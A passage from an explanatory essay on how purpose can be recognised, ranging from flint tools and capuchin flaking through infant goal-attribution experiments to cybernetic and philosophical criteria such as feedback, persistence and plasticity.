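Alfred Barnes turned this comparison into a measurement in *The Differences between Natural and Human Flaking on Prehistoric Flint Implements* (1939). When a flake comes off a flint, it leaves a scar that meets the surface that took the force at an angle. Toolmakers mostly keep this angle acute, because it is hard to detach a controlled flake from a blunt edge, whereas flaking by pressure in the ground has no such bias. Barnes compared the angles on human tools with those on naturally broken flints, and proposed that a collection should count as human work only if no more than 25% of its angles were 90° or greater, a test the eoliths failed.

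Barnes's rule applies to collections because a single flint is weak evidence. Suppose, for illustration, that 15% of the angles on tools and 60% of those on naturally broken flints are obtuse, and that the flints are independent of one another. One acute angle favours a toolmaker by only about 2 to 1. If two angles out of ten are obtuse, the collection favours a toolmaker by about 26 to 1, and if six are obtuse, it favours nature by about 200 to 1. The calculation assumes a fair sample, but eolith collectors picked up the stones that looked most like tools.

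A more recent discovery complicated the comparison. *Wild Monkeys Flake Stone Tools* (2016), by Tomos Proffitt and colleagues, describes bearded capuchins in Serra da Capivara National Park in Brazil. The monkeys pound one stone against another, which breaks off sharp-edged flakes, and they often lick the dust, perhaps for minerals or lichen. The researchers examined 111 broken stones, some collected just after the monkeys dropped them. About half of the flakes had the shell-like fracture surface that archaeologists associate with deliberate toolmaking, but the researchers never saw a monkey cut anything with a flake.

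The monkeys presumably pound stones for some purpose, but researchers had to watch them to establish that the purpose was not to make flakes. Anyone who finds similar flakes in old sediment now has to consider three explanations: a toolmaker, a geological process, or an animal with another purpose. A baseline drawn from geology alone accounts only for geological processes.

Someone who believes that God intended every frost and landslide can still use all of this evidence, and can measure a flint's angles to judge whether a person struck it. But the believer has no similar collection of flints that God did not intend.

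### Wolfram's doubt about any general sign

Archaeologists also know a good deal about the creatures whose tools they are looking for. *Showing Off to the Universe* (Wolfram, 2018) considers what could reveal purpose to an observer who shares no history or culture with the maker. Wind can make hexagons in sand, and a storm at Saturn's north pole is hexagonal, although Immanuel Kant thought that anyone who found a regular hexagon drawn in the sand could only imagine a rational cause for it. Gravity keeps the Trojan asteroids in an equilateral triangle with Jupiter and the Sun, so an advanced alien civilisation that moved planets into the same shape to announce itself might not be recognised. Wolfram concludes that the aliens could do nothing to "prove their purpose".

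Shape was not much help in identifying design on Earth either. While writing *A New Kind of Science*, Wolfram looked at three large circles visible from space, in New Zealand, Mauritania and Quebec, and had to contact people to find out whether any were artificial. Only the New Zealand circle was artificial. It marks the edge of a national park, outside which people had felled the trees.

There is also a more general reason for his doubt. Physical systems can usually be described as maximising or minimising some quantity, so one can always say that the stars are where they are in order to do that. Human beings also operate according to physics, so calling this "just physics" does not rule out purpose. Wolfram says that we ordinarily talk about purpose when doing so is simpler than describing the mechanism, but what seems simple depends on the observer. In one of his notes, he points out that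 a system generating the digits of π would seem to serve a meaningful purpose only to someone who knew traditional mathematics.

Wolfram considers one possible sign of purpose, that a system does little beyond what the supposed purpose requires. His examples are cellular automata, rows of coloured cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its present colour and those of its neighbours. Starting from one black cell, rule 254 produces a solid triangle that widens steadily. Rule 30 produces a pattern that widens at the same steady rate but has an irregular interior. Someone who wanted a uniformly expanding pattern would more plausibly have chosen rule 254, because much of what rule 30 does is irrelevant to that aim.

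An extension of this idea is that a system may have been set up for a purpose if it is the smallest or most efficient one that achieves it. Wolfram tested this on rules that double the width of a pattern. With three colours, and a cell that responds to itself and its two nearest neighbours, there are 27 possible situations and three possible responses to each, which makes 3<sup>27</sup>, or 7,625,597,484,987, rules. Wolfram's search, which was in effect exhaustive, found 4,277 that double their input, or about one in 1.8 billion. One of them does so in fewer steps than any other three-colour rule.

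If we had named doubling as the purpose in advance, finding such a rule would be strong evidence that it wasn't chosen at random. But these rules have many other features that could count as purposes, so choosing doubling afterwards would repeat the mistake with the ten coins. An interest in efficiency helps a little, because an engineer who wanted to double patterns would have a reason to look for the fastest rule.

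Wolfram himself raises several problems with the test. Engineers rarely produce minimal systems, and his own example of a design in a traditional engineering style uses six colours and works slowly. Identifying the minimal rule can also be arbitrarily hard. A search for minimal rules could even occur in nature without any purpose behind it. The test also requires knowing the mechanism, but a radio astronomer may have only the signal, which many different mechanisms could have produced.

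Wolfram argues that even a signal that is easy to describe as the solution to a problem but hard to produce mechanically would not establish purpose, because one can always, in principle, set up a mechanism that tries every possibility until it finds the solution. This might take an enormous amount of computation, but computation alone isn't a sign of purpose. Wolfram thinks turbulence in the gas around a star probably soon does more computation than humans have done in their whole intellectual history.

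These arguments are convincing against the idea that any feature proves purpose wherever it appears. They are less convincing against the idea that a feature can be evidence of purpose, and Wolfram himself says that we can often manage to guess. A hexagon in the sand was better evidence of a person before anyone knew that wind could make one. How good the evidence is now depends on how often wind makes hexagons, which people can investigate.

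### A universe that is artificial throughout

The Polish writer Stanisław Lem imagined a case in which no such investigation could begin, because everything that investigators would regard as natural is already artificial. *Nova kosmogonie* (the Czech translation of a story known in English as "The New Cosmogony") presents a Nobel lecture by a fictional physicist, Alfred Testa. Testa credits the main idea to an obscure philosopher, Aristides Acheropoulos, who had wondered why astronomers never hear from other civilisations. Acheropoulos proposes that the oldest civilisations, which would be billions of years older than ours, no longer need machines because they change the laws of nature, and that the universe we observe is the result. In his view, we do not see them because the effects of their activity are everywhere.

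The story calls these civilisations the Players. According to Acheropoulos's first law, a less advanced civilisation cannot discover them, because they are silent and their activity is the cosmic background itself rather than something that stands out from it.

Acheropoulos admits that if the Players had had a creator's unlimited freedom, nobody could recognise what they had changed. But they arose from matter whose particular properties limited what they could do, so he hopes that their conduct still carries traces of how things began. Testa looks for evidence in what the laws achieve by comparing our physics with alternatives. If signals could travel faster for anyone who used more energy, a powerful Player could learn about its rivals sooner and attack them. If time could run backwards, a Player could undo the others' moves. The actual speed limit and the one-way direction of time prevent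 both, as we might expect if the Players had wanted a stable peace.

James's complaint applies here, because a different physics might have suited some other game equally well. Krob (2021), in *Hráč Stanisław Lem*, takes the story seriously as cosmology and finds more specific faults. Lem attributes the faint radiation across the sky to ancient clashes between Players with different physics, but on the standard account it is much older than the first stars. Krob also asks how regions could destroy one another if the story requires that no information pass between them.

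Testa makes one claim that observation could count against. He holds that the Players are still at work and that supposedly fixed quantities are therefore changing, including Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy. If physicists measured such a change, it would be some evidence for the Players over unchanging laws, although an impersonal process might also alter the constants.

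## How people recognise purpose in themselves and in others

People usually know at once what they are trying to do, whereas archaeologists took decades to settle which flints somebody had shaped on purpose. Someone running for a bus knows they are trying to catch it without comparing the run to a purposeless one. If people know their own purposes directly, the resident of the workshop has always had an example of purpose, and may not need to compare it with something purposeless to recognise it.

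### Knowing one's own purpose

The philosopher G. F. Schueler defended this kind of direct knowledge in 2009 against eliminativists, who hold that neuroscience may one day show that human purposes do not exist. *Critique of an Argument for the Reality of Purpose* (Frederick, 2012) sets out two arguments that Schueler used against them.

Schueler argues that purpose is not a theoretical concept like "electron". We believe in electrons only because theories that mention them explain what we observe, and we would drop them if a better theory did without them, as chemists dropped phlogiston. But a person who runs down the street to escape attackers is simply aware of trying to get away, and does not have to watch the running, form a hypothesis about what it is for, and test it. A better explanation of the leg movements therefore could not show that the runner had no such purpose.

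The other argument is a regress. If working something out is always done for a purpose, then people who knew their purposes only by working them out would also have to work out the purpose of doing that, and so on without end. This argument is weaker than it looks, because working something out need not be purposeful. The brain computes how far away a cup is without anybody setting out to do so, and if it identified people's purposes in the same automatic way, there would be no regress.

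Frederick concedes to Schueler that we did not invent the concept of purpose to explain behaviour and do not normally work out what our own purposes are, but argues that every concept is theoretical in another sense, because we can be mistaken when we apply it. People who think they see a rock will change their minds if their hands pass through it. In experiments, people who briefly saw a black four of hearts mistakenly reported an ordinary card, without consciously inferring anything. Introspection goes wrong too, since people often misreport what influenced their actions. Frederick concludes that we could conceivably be mistaken whenever we seem to find a purpose in ourselves. We might even go on seeming to have purposes after learning that we have none, just as the two lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion still look unequal after we have measured them.

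Ordinary mistakes about purpose are very different from a universal one. Frederick gives the example of thinking a woman is waving when she is shooing away a bug, but she has a purpose either way. Frederick claims only that a universal mistake is conceivable. That seems right, but it gives us little reason to think we are making one.

Neither philosopher shows that a person could have the concept of purpose without anything purposeless to contrast it with. Everyone who knows what it is like to walk to a door also knows what it is like to stumble, hiccup or be pushed. We don't consult these experiences each time we act, but they may be part of how we learned the difference between doing something and having it happen to us. Nobody has lived without them, so nobody can report whether a person who had would still have the concept. A believer may say that hiccups have a purpose too, but the person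 hiccuping would not be aware of it.

A person can also know their purpose directly without knowing why their action should achieve it. *Two Kinds of Purposive Action* (Butterfill, 2001) describes a woman who surprises herself by kissing a man to console him. She is sure of her purpose, but she doesn't at first know why a kiss should console him, and has to work that out much as she would if someone else had kissed him.

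### From one's own case to anything else

A person's awareness of trying to do something doesn't extend to other people's purposes. Schueler thinks we get the concept of purpose from being agents ourselves, then apply it to other people as we would any theoretical concept, according to how well it explains what they do. Someone who refused to apply it to others could make almost no sense of what they say. This is a good reason to think that other people have purposes, but it depends on comparing an explanation that includes purposes with a rival that leaves them out, a comparison that seemed unnecessary in one's own case.

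The resident differs even more from a torpedo. The resident knows what it is to aim at something, and has to decide which part of that experience the torpedo might share. It cannot be awareness of reasons if Butterfill is right that infants, dogs and rats act purposefully while showing no sign of reflecting on reasons. It might be the way the resident corrects a movement that goes astray. Rosenblueth and colleagues also appealed to voluntary action in 1943 to support a concept that they applied to machines. But anyone can observe such corrections from outside, so the evidence about the torpedo would come from watching it, though the resident's own experience may have suggested what to look for.

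Infants do not seem to depend entirely on their own case either. *Goal representation in the infant brain* describes a debate over whether infants understand goals by matching what they see to actions they can perform. A growing number of studies link infants' skill at acting with their ability to interpret actions, but infants also find goals in the movements of non-human objects that no infant could imitate. According to the review *When shapes are more than shapes*, babies only a couple of days old turn towards simple shapes that start moving by themselves or change speed.

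### Cardboard triangles

In the classic demonstration with adults, Heider and Simmel's *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (1944), 34 undergraduate women watched a film of about two and a half minutes and wrote down what happened. The film showed animated cardboard cut-outs of a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc moving around a rectangle with a flap that opened like a door. Only one woman described it almost entirely in geometrical terms, and even she eventually called the large triangle "he". The rest described living things, mostly people but in two cases birds, and 19 told a connected story. In a typical story, two men fight over a woman, who hides indoors and then escapes with the one she prefers.

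A second group of 36 women answered questions about the shapes as if the shapes were people. All but one described the large triangle with words such as "aggressive" or "bully", and 33 said the disc went into the house for protection or to get away from the fight.

The viewers could compare the moving shapes with a rectangle, the house, that stayed still. Except for the one who gave a geometrical description, every viewer in the first group described the shapes as moving the door, never the reverse, although they saw only a triangle and a line changing position together. Heider and Simmel did not try a film in which everything moved as the triangles did, so it is hard to tell how much the stationary house contributed to these descriptions.

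They showed the film backwards to another 44 women. All but two again described human actions, but their stories varied much more. In one, the large triangle was a man in a cell that represented Fate. People evidently don't need the original sequence of events to see purposes in the shapes. The experiment lacked a group that watched the same shapes move at random. More than seventy years later, *Attributing Social Meaning to Animated Shapes* tested the effect on 66 people with 32 new animations, but the researchers designed these, too, to depict social plots.

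In one obvious sense, the viewers were wrong to see purpose in the cardboard, because the only purposes involved were those of the people who moved it. Heider and Simmel were not asking whether the viewers were correct. But their film shows how readily people see purpose, which makes people's impressions look like rather weak evidence that purpose is there.

### A jump over nothing

A viewer who sees a bully in a triangle has heard many stories about bullies. In *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*, Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues (1995) tested infants, who have not heard such stories. The infants watched a small circle repeatedly approach a large one by jumping over a rectangle between them. Once they had lost interest, the experimenters removed the rectangle. The small circle then either jumped as before or moved straight to the large circle.

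Infants tend to look longer at events that violate their expectations, as Baillargeon, Scott and Bian (2016) explain in a review. The infants looked longer at the familiar jump than at the new straight line. If they had merely got used to a certain movement, the straight line should have surprised them instead.

A control group saw the same jumps, but the rectangle stood out of the way, so the circle jumped over nothing from the start. These infants did not look longer at the jump in the test. Both groups had seen the circle move in the same way, so the difference in looking time came from whether the jump had been needed to get past an obstacle.

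Csibra and Gergely (1998), in *The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations*, attribute this to a "principle of rational action". On their account, infants treat an end state as the goal of an action only if the action looks like the most justifiable way of reaching it in the circumstances. The infant has to relate the movement to where it ends and what is in the way, but doesn't have to think that the circle wants or believes anything, and the circle doesn't have to look alive. Csibra et al. (1999), in *Goal attribution without agency cues*, concluded that infants rely on this principle and not on recognising particular kinds of object, such as people or animals.

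Later experiments mostly support the original finding. In a test reported in *Young Children's Understanding of Helping as Increasing Another Agent's Utility* (2025), 24 twelve-month-olds watched one character clear the way to an object and another approach it either directly or by an unnecessary detour. They looked longer at the detour, and the Bayes factor, a kind of likelihood ratio, was about 324 in favour of the hypothesis that infants expect efficient movement. This result is evidence only about the infants, not about the character they watched.

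Infants seem to rely more on an action's efficiency than on the presence of a barrier when judging whether the action has a goal. *Nine-months-old infants do not need to know what the agent prefers* (2012) separated the two by showing infants an agent that took a much wider path around a wall than it needed to. *Infants’ Understanding of Object-Directed Action* (2016), a review, reports that such inefficient movement may prevent seven- to twelve-month-old infants from treating an action as goal-directed.

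There is also reason for caution. A related study found that 14-month-olds copied an unusual action only if the adult had freely chosen it, which seemed to be further evidence that they understand rational action. Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012), in *Rethinking ‘Rational Imitation’ in 14-Month-Old Infants*, changed how eye-catching the surroundings were and got the opposite pattern, so they think distraction explains the result better. This does not overturn the experiments with circles, which used a different method. But those experiments measured how long infants looked, and *Actions Seen through Babies’ Eyes* found that this measure can suggest different expectations from those suggested by where infants look in advance.

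The infants saw the same circle with and without an obstacle, so they did not need a second circle without a goal for contrast. The resident could use this method with a single torpedo, but it would not rule out every explanation without a goal. A rubber band stretched over a block, for example, takes the shortest available path between its two ends, and it snaps straight if somebody removes the block.

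The infants had also spent a year around objects, such as cups and blankets, that stay where people put them. Because experimenters can't remove that experience, none of these studies can show whether someone who had met only goal-seeking things would respond to the circle in the same way.

### Chases that people miss

Stories and ratings also cannot separate what people see from what they work out afterwards, as the review *Perceiving animacy from kinematics* points out. Gao, Newman and Scholl addressed this in *The Psychophysics of Chasing* (2009) by setting a task with right and wrong answers. Several identical discs move around a screen, and in some trials one of them, the "wolf", pursues another, the "sheep". The observer says whether there is a chase.

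The researchers varied how far the wolf could stray from a direct course. At 0° it always headed straight for the sheep, while at 30° it could head up to 30° to either side of it. Observers detected the chase well when the wolf strayed only a little, but much less well as the angle grew. In another version, observers steered the sheep themselves, and a wolf that strayed by an intermediate amount could stalk them successfully because they did not notice it in time.

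A stalking wolf's movements still provide plenty of evidence of a chase. If every permitted direction is equally likely, a wolf set to 90° approaches a stationary sheep at an average of 64% of its full speed. A disc without a target, which may move in any direction, would head within 90° of the sheep half the time. Each new heading within that range is therefore twice as likely to come from a wolf as from a disc without a target, if the two were equally likely beforehand, and ten independent headings raise the ratio to 1,024 to 1. At 30°, the ratio is 6 to 1 for one heading and about 60 million to 1 for ten. An observer who had a computer and knew which two discs to watch could therefore detect chases that nobody can see.

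People also see chases that are not there. *Life is in motion (through a chick’s eye)* describes the "wolfpack effect", in which darts that point towards a dot seem to interact with it even though they move at random.

The idea that purposeful behaviour stands out from its surroundings is only roughly true of chases. *Linking perceptual animacy to attention* found that each additional item on the screen slowed observers about twice as much when they were searching for a chase as when they were searching for objects of the same colour, so finding a chase took some effort. Using more realistic displays, *Realistic and complex visual chasing behaviors trigger the perception of intentionality* (2023) found that people were better at picking out the sheep than the wolf, although the wolf is the one pursuing a target. Kawabe (2025), in *Implied object direction from eye location enhances animacy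 ratings*, found that the position of a shape's eyes can make it seem more alive without making a chase easier to detect.

These observers had the most explicit contrast, because randomly moving discs shared the screen with the wolf, and in some trials no disc chased another. If every disc in every trial pursued another, "yes" would always be the right answer to whether there was a chase, and the experimenters would have to ask instead which disc was chasing which.

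### Purposes for nearly everything

People accept purposes for trees and rocks as well as for moving shapes, which at least behave a little like animals. Training in science reduces this tendency without removing it. Kelemen, Rottman and Seston (2013), in *Professional physical scientists display tenacious teleological tendencies*, asked 80 physical scientists to judge whether statements such as "Trees produce oxygen so that animals can breathe" were true. The half with unlimited time accepted 15% of the unscientific statements about purpose, and the half with just over three seconds per statement accepted 29%.

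Rottman et al. (2017) report that time pressure did not have a matching effect on the control statements, and that it also made students and humanities professors more accepting of purpose-based statements. A summary by the British Psychological Society notes that the humanities scholars accepted no more of the purpose-based statements than the scientists did, so specialised knowledge of physics or chemistry does not seem to make people less likely to accept them.

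The researchers conclude that explaining things by their purpose is a default that education masks. This is plausible, but the sentence about trees is also easy to misjudge in three seconds. Trees do produce oxygen and animals do breathe it, so only "so that" is false, and a hurried reader may check the two facts but not the claimed connection between them. The control statements rule out general carelessness, but they rule out this mistake only if they also join true facts in a similarly misleading way.

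Even under pressure, the scientists rejected about seven in ten of the statements, so they were far from believing that everything has a purpose. The statements were also about what things are for, not what they try to do.

The study compares hurried people with unhurried ones, and neither group had a purposeless tree to look at. The extra time may have let the unhurried people think about how trees work. A tree releases oxygen as a by-product of making sugar from light, water and carbon dioxide, and would do so even if no animals breathed it.

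## Criteria based on how a system responds to disturbance

Someone who wants to know whether a torpedo is steering for a ship can push it off course and see whether it turns back. The observer can then compare the same torpedo's behaviour before and after the push, much as the infants compared a circle's behaviour with and without an obstacle. Philosophers and engineers have tried to specify which responses, to which disturbances, would show that a system has a goal. If they succeeded, the resident of the workshop could recognise purpose without any purposeless machines for comparison.

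### Clocks that run down and clocks that rewind

The fact that a process ends in a certain state is not enough to show that the state is its goal, as the American philosopher Ralph Barton Perry explained in *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation* (1917). People say that a process "tends" towards a state whenever its later stages differ strikingly from its earlier ones. Cooling water tends to freeze, a sliding body tends to stop, and the energy of the universe tends to spread out as heat until it can do no more work. We notice ice and rest, but they have no special place in the laws that produce them. A body that is slowing down obeys the same law throughout, so there is no more reason to say that it slows in order to stop than to say that it slows in order to reach any of the lower speeds it passes through on the way.

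Perry applied this to living things as well. Organisms grow towards maturity and then death, but if growth were only that, it would be no more purposeful than freezing. Favourable conditions don't make a process purposeful either. The slope of the land favours a river's flow to the sea, but it is just one of the causes of the flow. Every lawful process leads to something, so all of them would count as purposeful under a criterion of this kind.

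Perry then described a narrower tendency, which is to *maintain* a state. Suppose an organism is in state O, the environment changes that state by an amount E, and the organism responds by an amount R. In slightly simplified notation, the organism maintains its state if:

O + E − R = O

R therefore has to match E, whatever E is. Perry wrote the pattern as I − 1 = 0, II − 2 = 0, III − 3 = 0, with Roman numerals for the environment and Arabic ones for the organism. A single match proves little. If a furnace comes on one evening while a window is open, a timer may have switched it on. But if it runs a little when the window is open a crack, longer when the window is wide open, and stops when the sun comes out, a timer is a poor explanation. According to Perry, the proof of such a mechanism is that its action is "regularly complementary to varying disturbances".

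Perry illustrated the difference with clocks. An ordinary clock tends towards equilibrium, because its mainspring unwinds until the clock stops. It would tend to maintain its state only if a further mechanism restored the tension whenever the spring ran down, as one might in a self-winding clock. For most of the day, an observer who watches only the hands cannot tell the two clocks apart.

Recovering from a disturbance is not enough to show purpose either. A candle flame bent by a gust regains its shape afterwards, but Perry argued that the flame has done nothing to counteract the gust. The causes that shaped it before are still operating in the same way. A thermostat, by contrast, counteracts the cold by keeping the furnace burning while the cold lasts. An observer will therefore learn more from a lasting disturbance than from a brief one, after which the flame and the house both return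 to normal.

Behaviour that starts before a disturbance takes effect is the hardest to detect this way. A migratory bird flies south when the weather has only begun to turn, and so avoids the winter that would have harmed it. Perry called this preparatory adjustment. Since nothing upsets the bird's condition, an observer would have no recovery to watch for and would have to compare the whole flight with the whole change of season.

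Perry doubted that any of this was purpose. He didn't think it absurd to call the thermostat's set temperature "good" and an open window "bad", but he preferred to keep such words for behaviour that an organism can modify. He thought that a purposeful response must occur *because of* its result. An automatic mechanism's response produces a constant result, but it follows from the stimulus by a fixed rule and does not occur because of that result.

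### Feedback and the 1943 classification

Twenty-six years later, Rosenblueth and colleagues were more willing to call machines purposeful. They defined purposeful behaviour as part of a longer classification, which considers only an object's inputs and outputs, not how it works inside.

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow first divided behaviour into active and passive. In active behaviour the object supplies the energy, whereas a thrown stone or a soaring bird is passive because it uses energy from outside. They then divided active behaviour into purposeful and purposeless, and purposeful behaviour according to whether signals from the goal guide it. A snake's strike at a frog is purposeful but does not involve feedback, because it is too fast for the snake's eyes to correct. Finally, they asked whether the object predicts. An amoeba following a source and a bloodhound following a trail do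 not, but a cat runs towards where the mouse is about to be. Throwing a stone at a moving target takes a higher order of prediction, because the thrower must foresee the paths of both the stone and the target.

The classification has some inconsistencies. The paper equates purposeless behaviour with random behaviour, but its own example of a clock is orderly and still purposeless. It also states that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to need negative feedback, then counts the snake's strike as purposeful behaviour without it. *Organisms as Agents* (Nahas 2025), a dissertation on purpose in biology, suggests that the paper uses "feedback" in two senses. A signal from the frog starts the strike, but feedback in the strict sense must guide the behaviour continuously.

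James Watt's governor for the steam engine, invented in 1788, is a simple example of continuous guidance. The engine's speed and its steam valve control each other. *The Engineering of Purpose*, a history of such devices, explains that two metal balls spin around a shaft that the engine drives. If the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and partly close the valve, which slows the engine. If the engine slows, the balls drop and let in more steam.

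A heated room shows what feedback adds. Suppose the walls lose one unit of heat for every degree by which the room is warmer than the street, and a heater supplies nine units for every degree by which the room is below 20 °C. The temperature T settles where the gains equal the losses:

9 × (20 − T) = T − T<sub>outside</sub>

When it is 0 °C outside, the room settles at 18 °C. If it warms to 10 °C outside, the room warms only to 19 °C. If somebody cuts the wire from the thermometer while it is 0 °C outside, and the heater jams at its current output of 18 units, the room stays at 18 °C, so the change can't be detected from the room's temperature. But when it warms to 10 °C outside, the room reaches 28 °C.

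The resident of the workshop could therefore make a machine without a goal by cutting the heater's wire, and compare it with the intact heater. A change in the weather would not settle whether the jammed heater has a goal, because it keeps the room 18 degrees warmer than the street in any weather, and a believer in universal purpose could call that its new goal. Opening a window is a better test. If someone does this on the cold day and doubles the rate of heat loss, the jammed heater's output stays the same and the room cools from 18 °C to 9 °C. With the wire intact, the room would have cooled only to about 16.4 °C.

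The way machines respond to disturbance also supports the paper's case against the view that all machines are purposeful. If you push a clock's minute hand forward ten minutes, the clock runs ten minutes fast from then on. If you knock a gun sideways, the bullet goes wherever the barrel now points. Nudging the ball on a roulette wheel replaces one unpredictable number with another. Unlike these machines, a target-seeking torpedo that is knocked off course steers back toward its target.

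Disabling one part can also reveal a goal that only the whole system has, like that of Ackoff's paired window and furnace controls. Nahas describes a 1915 thought experiment by the philosopher and psychologist Edwin Holt about a creature with an eye on one side and a fin on the other. Light on the eye makes the fin beat, so the creature turns in a circle. With a second eye and fin arranged the other way round, it swims towards the light, because whenever it turns too far, the light reaches the other eye and turns it back. Covering one eye would presumably make it circle again.

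Feedback can also make a goal-directed system fail. Suppose a machine is 8 metres to the right of its proper line. If each correction covers half the distance, the error shrinks to 4 metres, then 2, then 1. If each correction is two and a half times the distance, the machine ends up 12 metres to the left, then 18 to the right, then 27 to the left. Every correction is in the right direction, but the machine ends up further from the line each time. Rosenblueth and colleagues compared this failure to the movements of patients with a damaged cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in coordination. When such a patient lifts a glass of water to drink, the hand swings more and more widely until the water spills. An observer who only counted recoveries would conclude that neither the machine nor the patient had a goal.

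### Taylor's objections

The philosopher Richard Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, thought the 1943 definitions were far too broad. If behaviour is any change of an object with respect to its surroundings, an object that stays still while things move around it is behaving. The definition of a goal also relied on the unexplained word "correlation". Taylor took it to mean only that two things stand in some mutual relation. In that sense, a stone reaches a correlation with the ground when it lands.

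He also described a torpedo that a ship pulls in by a rope. The torpedo reaches the ship, and the rope brings it back if a wave pushes it aside, but nobody would say that it was seeking the ship. The 1943 classification could exclude this example, because only active behaviour could be purposeful and the torpedo's behaviour is passive, since the energy comes from the ship.

Rosenblueth and Wiener gave up that defence in their reply later that year. As Nahas notes, they now allowed for passive purposeful behaviour, and gave the movements of a compass and a weighted roulette wheel as examples. This was reasonable for the compass, since its needle returns to north after being pushed in any direction. But they had earlier used the roulette wheel as an example of a device designed to be purposeless, and now adding a hidden weight was enough to make its behaviour purposeful. It is hard to see how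 they could then exclude the torpedo on the rope.

They also insisted that a purpose must be recognisable from the act itself, without studying the structure of whatever performs it. *The Engineering of Purpose* quotes a passage in which they imagined a car following a man along a road, and asked what important difference it would make to the analysis whether a human or a mechanism was steering. It would probably make very little difference to an analysis of how the car moves. But they introduced the car as having "the clear purpose of running him down", and an observer would need to establish that purpose.

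In his rejoinder, Taylor proposed that behaviour is purposeful only if the agent desires something still in the future and believes that the behaviour will help to bring it about. The belief need not be conscious. A man whose chair collapses under him can be said to have believed that it would hold, even if he had never thought about the chair. Taylor also pointed out that Perry had discussed almost the same thesis as the cyberneticists more than thirty years earlier, using the thermostat and the steam governor as examples.

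On Taylor's account, nothing in the workshop has a goal unless torpedoes have desires. He and his opponents could have agreed on how every torpedo would respond to every push, so further pushes would not have settled the dispute. His account also leaves a practical difficulty, because he accepted that we have to infer other people's purposes, and much of the evidence for what they desire is how they respond when something gets in their way.

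### A ball, a pendulum and a thermostat

Other philosophers kept the idea that behaviour reveals goals, but looked for a stricter test. Most relied on persistence and plasticity. A system is persistent if it returns to its course towards a goal after a disturbance, and plastic if it can reach the goal from different starting points or by different routes.

In *Scientific Explanation* (1953), R. B. Braithwaite called a system's behaviour plastic if, from a given state, the system would reach a certain end under more than one set of outside conditions. This criterion is easy to meet, since a dropped stone reaches the ground both in still air and in a breeze.

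The biologist Gerd Sommerhoff set a stricter criterion in *Analytical Biology* (1950), which can be illustrated with an automatic anti-aircraft gun. The aircraft's course c determines where the aircraft will be, E(c), and, through the gun's instruments, where the shell will burst, R(c). One hit shows only that E(c) = R(c) on that occasion. Sommerhoff in effect required that the two would still have matched if the aircraft had been on a different course. The match matters because a shell aimed for one course, c′, would miss an aircraft on another, c, so E(c) is different from R(c′). An observer can calculate these mismatched pairs and contrast them with the matched ones, so no gun has to miss.

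A ball in a bowl is a problem for all such tests, because it rolls back to the bottom whichever way you push it. A pendulum with a little friction similarly comes to rest hanging straight down. Ernest Nagel, the American philosopher of science, wanted to exclude both without excluding thermostats. In *The Structure of Science* (1961) and his Dewey Lectures of 1977, he required the variables involved in the disturbance and the compensation to be independent, so that at any given moment the value of one does not restrict the value of the other.

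A ball of mass m in a shallow bowl with radius of curvature r experiences a restoring force of about mgx/r when it is a small distance x from the bottom, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. The distance fixes the force, so the ball fails Nagel's condition. A heater in a cold room, however, can be on or off unless a thermostat links it to the temperature.

| System | Persistence | Plasticity | Independence |
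|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in a bowl | Returns unless pushed over the rim | Reaches the bottom from any side | No, position fixes the force |
| Pendulum with friction | Returns after a push | Reaches the lowest point from either side | No, angle fixes the force |
| Room with a thermostat | Returns if the heater is strong enough | Warms up with the window open or shut | Yes, a cold room can have the heater on or off |

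The results can depend on which state we take to be the goal. In a pendulum clock, the escapement gives the pendulum a small push on each swing. If a disturbance makes the swing too wide, friction gradually reduces it to its usual width, and if a disturbance makes it too narrow, the pushes build it up again. The clock therefore maintains the width of its swing, although it does nothing to correct the time it shows.

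They can also change with the choice of variables. A ball can be at any point in the bowl and moving at any speed, so its position and velocity are independent, and the velocity it acquires brings it back. A defender of Nagel can answer that velocity is just the rate at which position changes, whereas a heater is a separate part that compensates for the disturbance. That seems right, but it requires knowledge of how the system is put together, which Rosenblueth and Wiener wanted to do without.

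Measurements of the controlled quantity may not be enough to distinguish the ball from the heater. If a steady wind pushes the ball with force W, the ball settles Wr/mg from the bottom. Halving the radius of curvature halves that distance, just as doubling the strength of the heater's response roughly halves the room's shortfall from 20 °C. Wimsatt, in *Some Problems with the Concept of ‘Feedback’* (1971), observed that Taylor and others had criticised the 1943 account, but that the basic concept of feedback had not received the critical attention it deserved. The concept needs that attention because an engineer could draw the ball's motion as a feedback loop, in which distance produces force and force reduces distance, even though there is no wire that anyone could cut while leaving the bowl and the ball as they were.

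### Goals that are not there

A cat may crouch at a mousehole when the mouse has already left. This is a difficulty for the 1943 definition, because there is no mouse to reach and no signal from a mouse could be guiding the cat. Israel Scheffler discussed this problem of the missing goal object in *Thoughts on Teleology* (1959).

Perry had encountered this problem too. Nahas quotes a 1918 article in which Perry pointed out that a person can hunt for a pin when there isn't one. Perry said that finding a pin would complete the search the way a key would fit a certain lock, even if no such key exists. By this reasoning, we could say that the cat is after a mouse because it would catch one if one came out.

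This works for mice and pins, but not for impossible goals. Inventors have spent years trying to build perpetual motion machines, although no conditions would have let them succeed. The same behaviour can also fit several goals. The cat might equally catch a lizard that came out of the hole, so what it would catch does not show that it was waiting for a mouse. Scheffler suggested that we should look to the past when an animal has learned its behaviour. The cat may be crouching there because crouching at such holes has led to mice before. Perry also thought that purpose properly began with learning.

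A test in a workshop can mislead the observer if the goal object is missing. Suppose a torpedo circles when it detects no ship. In an empty pool it will keep circling, and will resume if somebody pushes it off course, so it looks like a machine whose goal is to go in circles. The observer has to put a ship in the pool to discover that the torpedo was searching, and a person who had never thought of ships would have no reason to do so.

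### Measuring how goal-directed something is

If persistence and plasticity vary, goal-directedness may be a matter of degree. In *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, Lee and McShea (2020) proposed measuring it this way to turn an old philosophical dispute into an empirical one.

The bacterium *E. coli* moves towards food by swimming roughly straight for a second or so, then tumbling and setting off in a random direction. It tumbles less often when the concentration of food is rising, so its runs towards food last longer. An experimenter could measure persistence by turning bacteria away from the food and timing how long they take to make progress towards it again. To measure plasticity, the experimenter could release them from many different places and count how many reach the food.

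Such a scale would help the resident just as the varying strength of gravity helped Newton. The resident could compare a torpedo that recovers from nearly every push with one that recovers from only a few, without needing a machine that scores zero.

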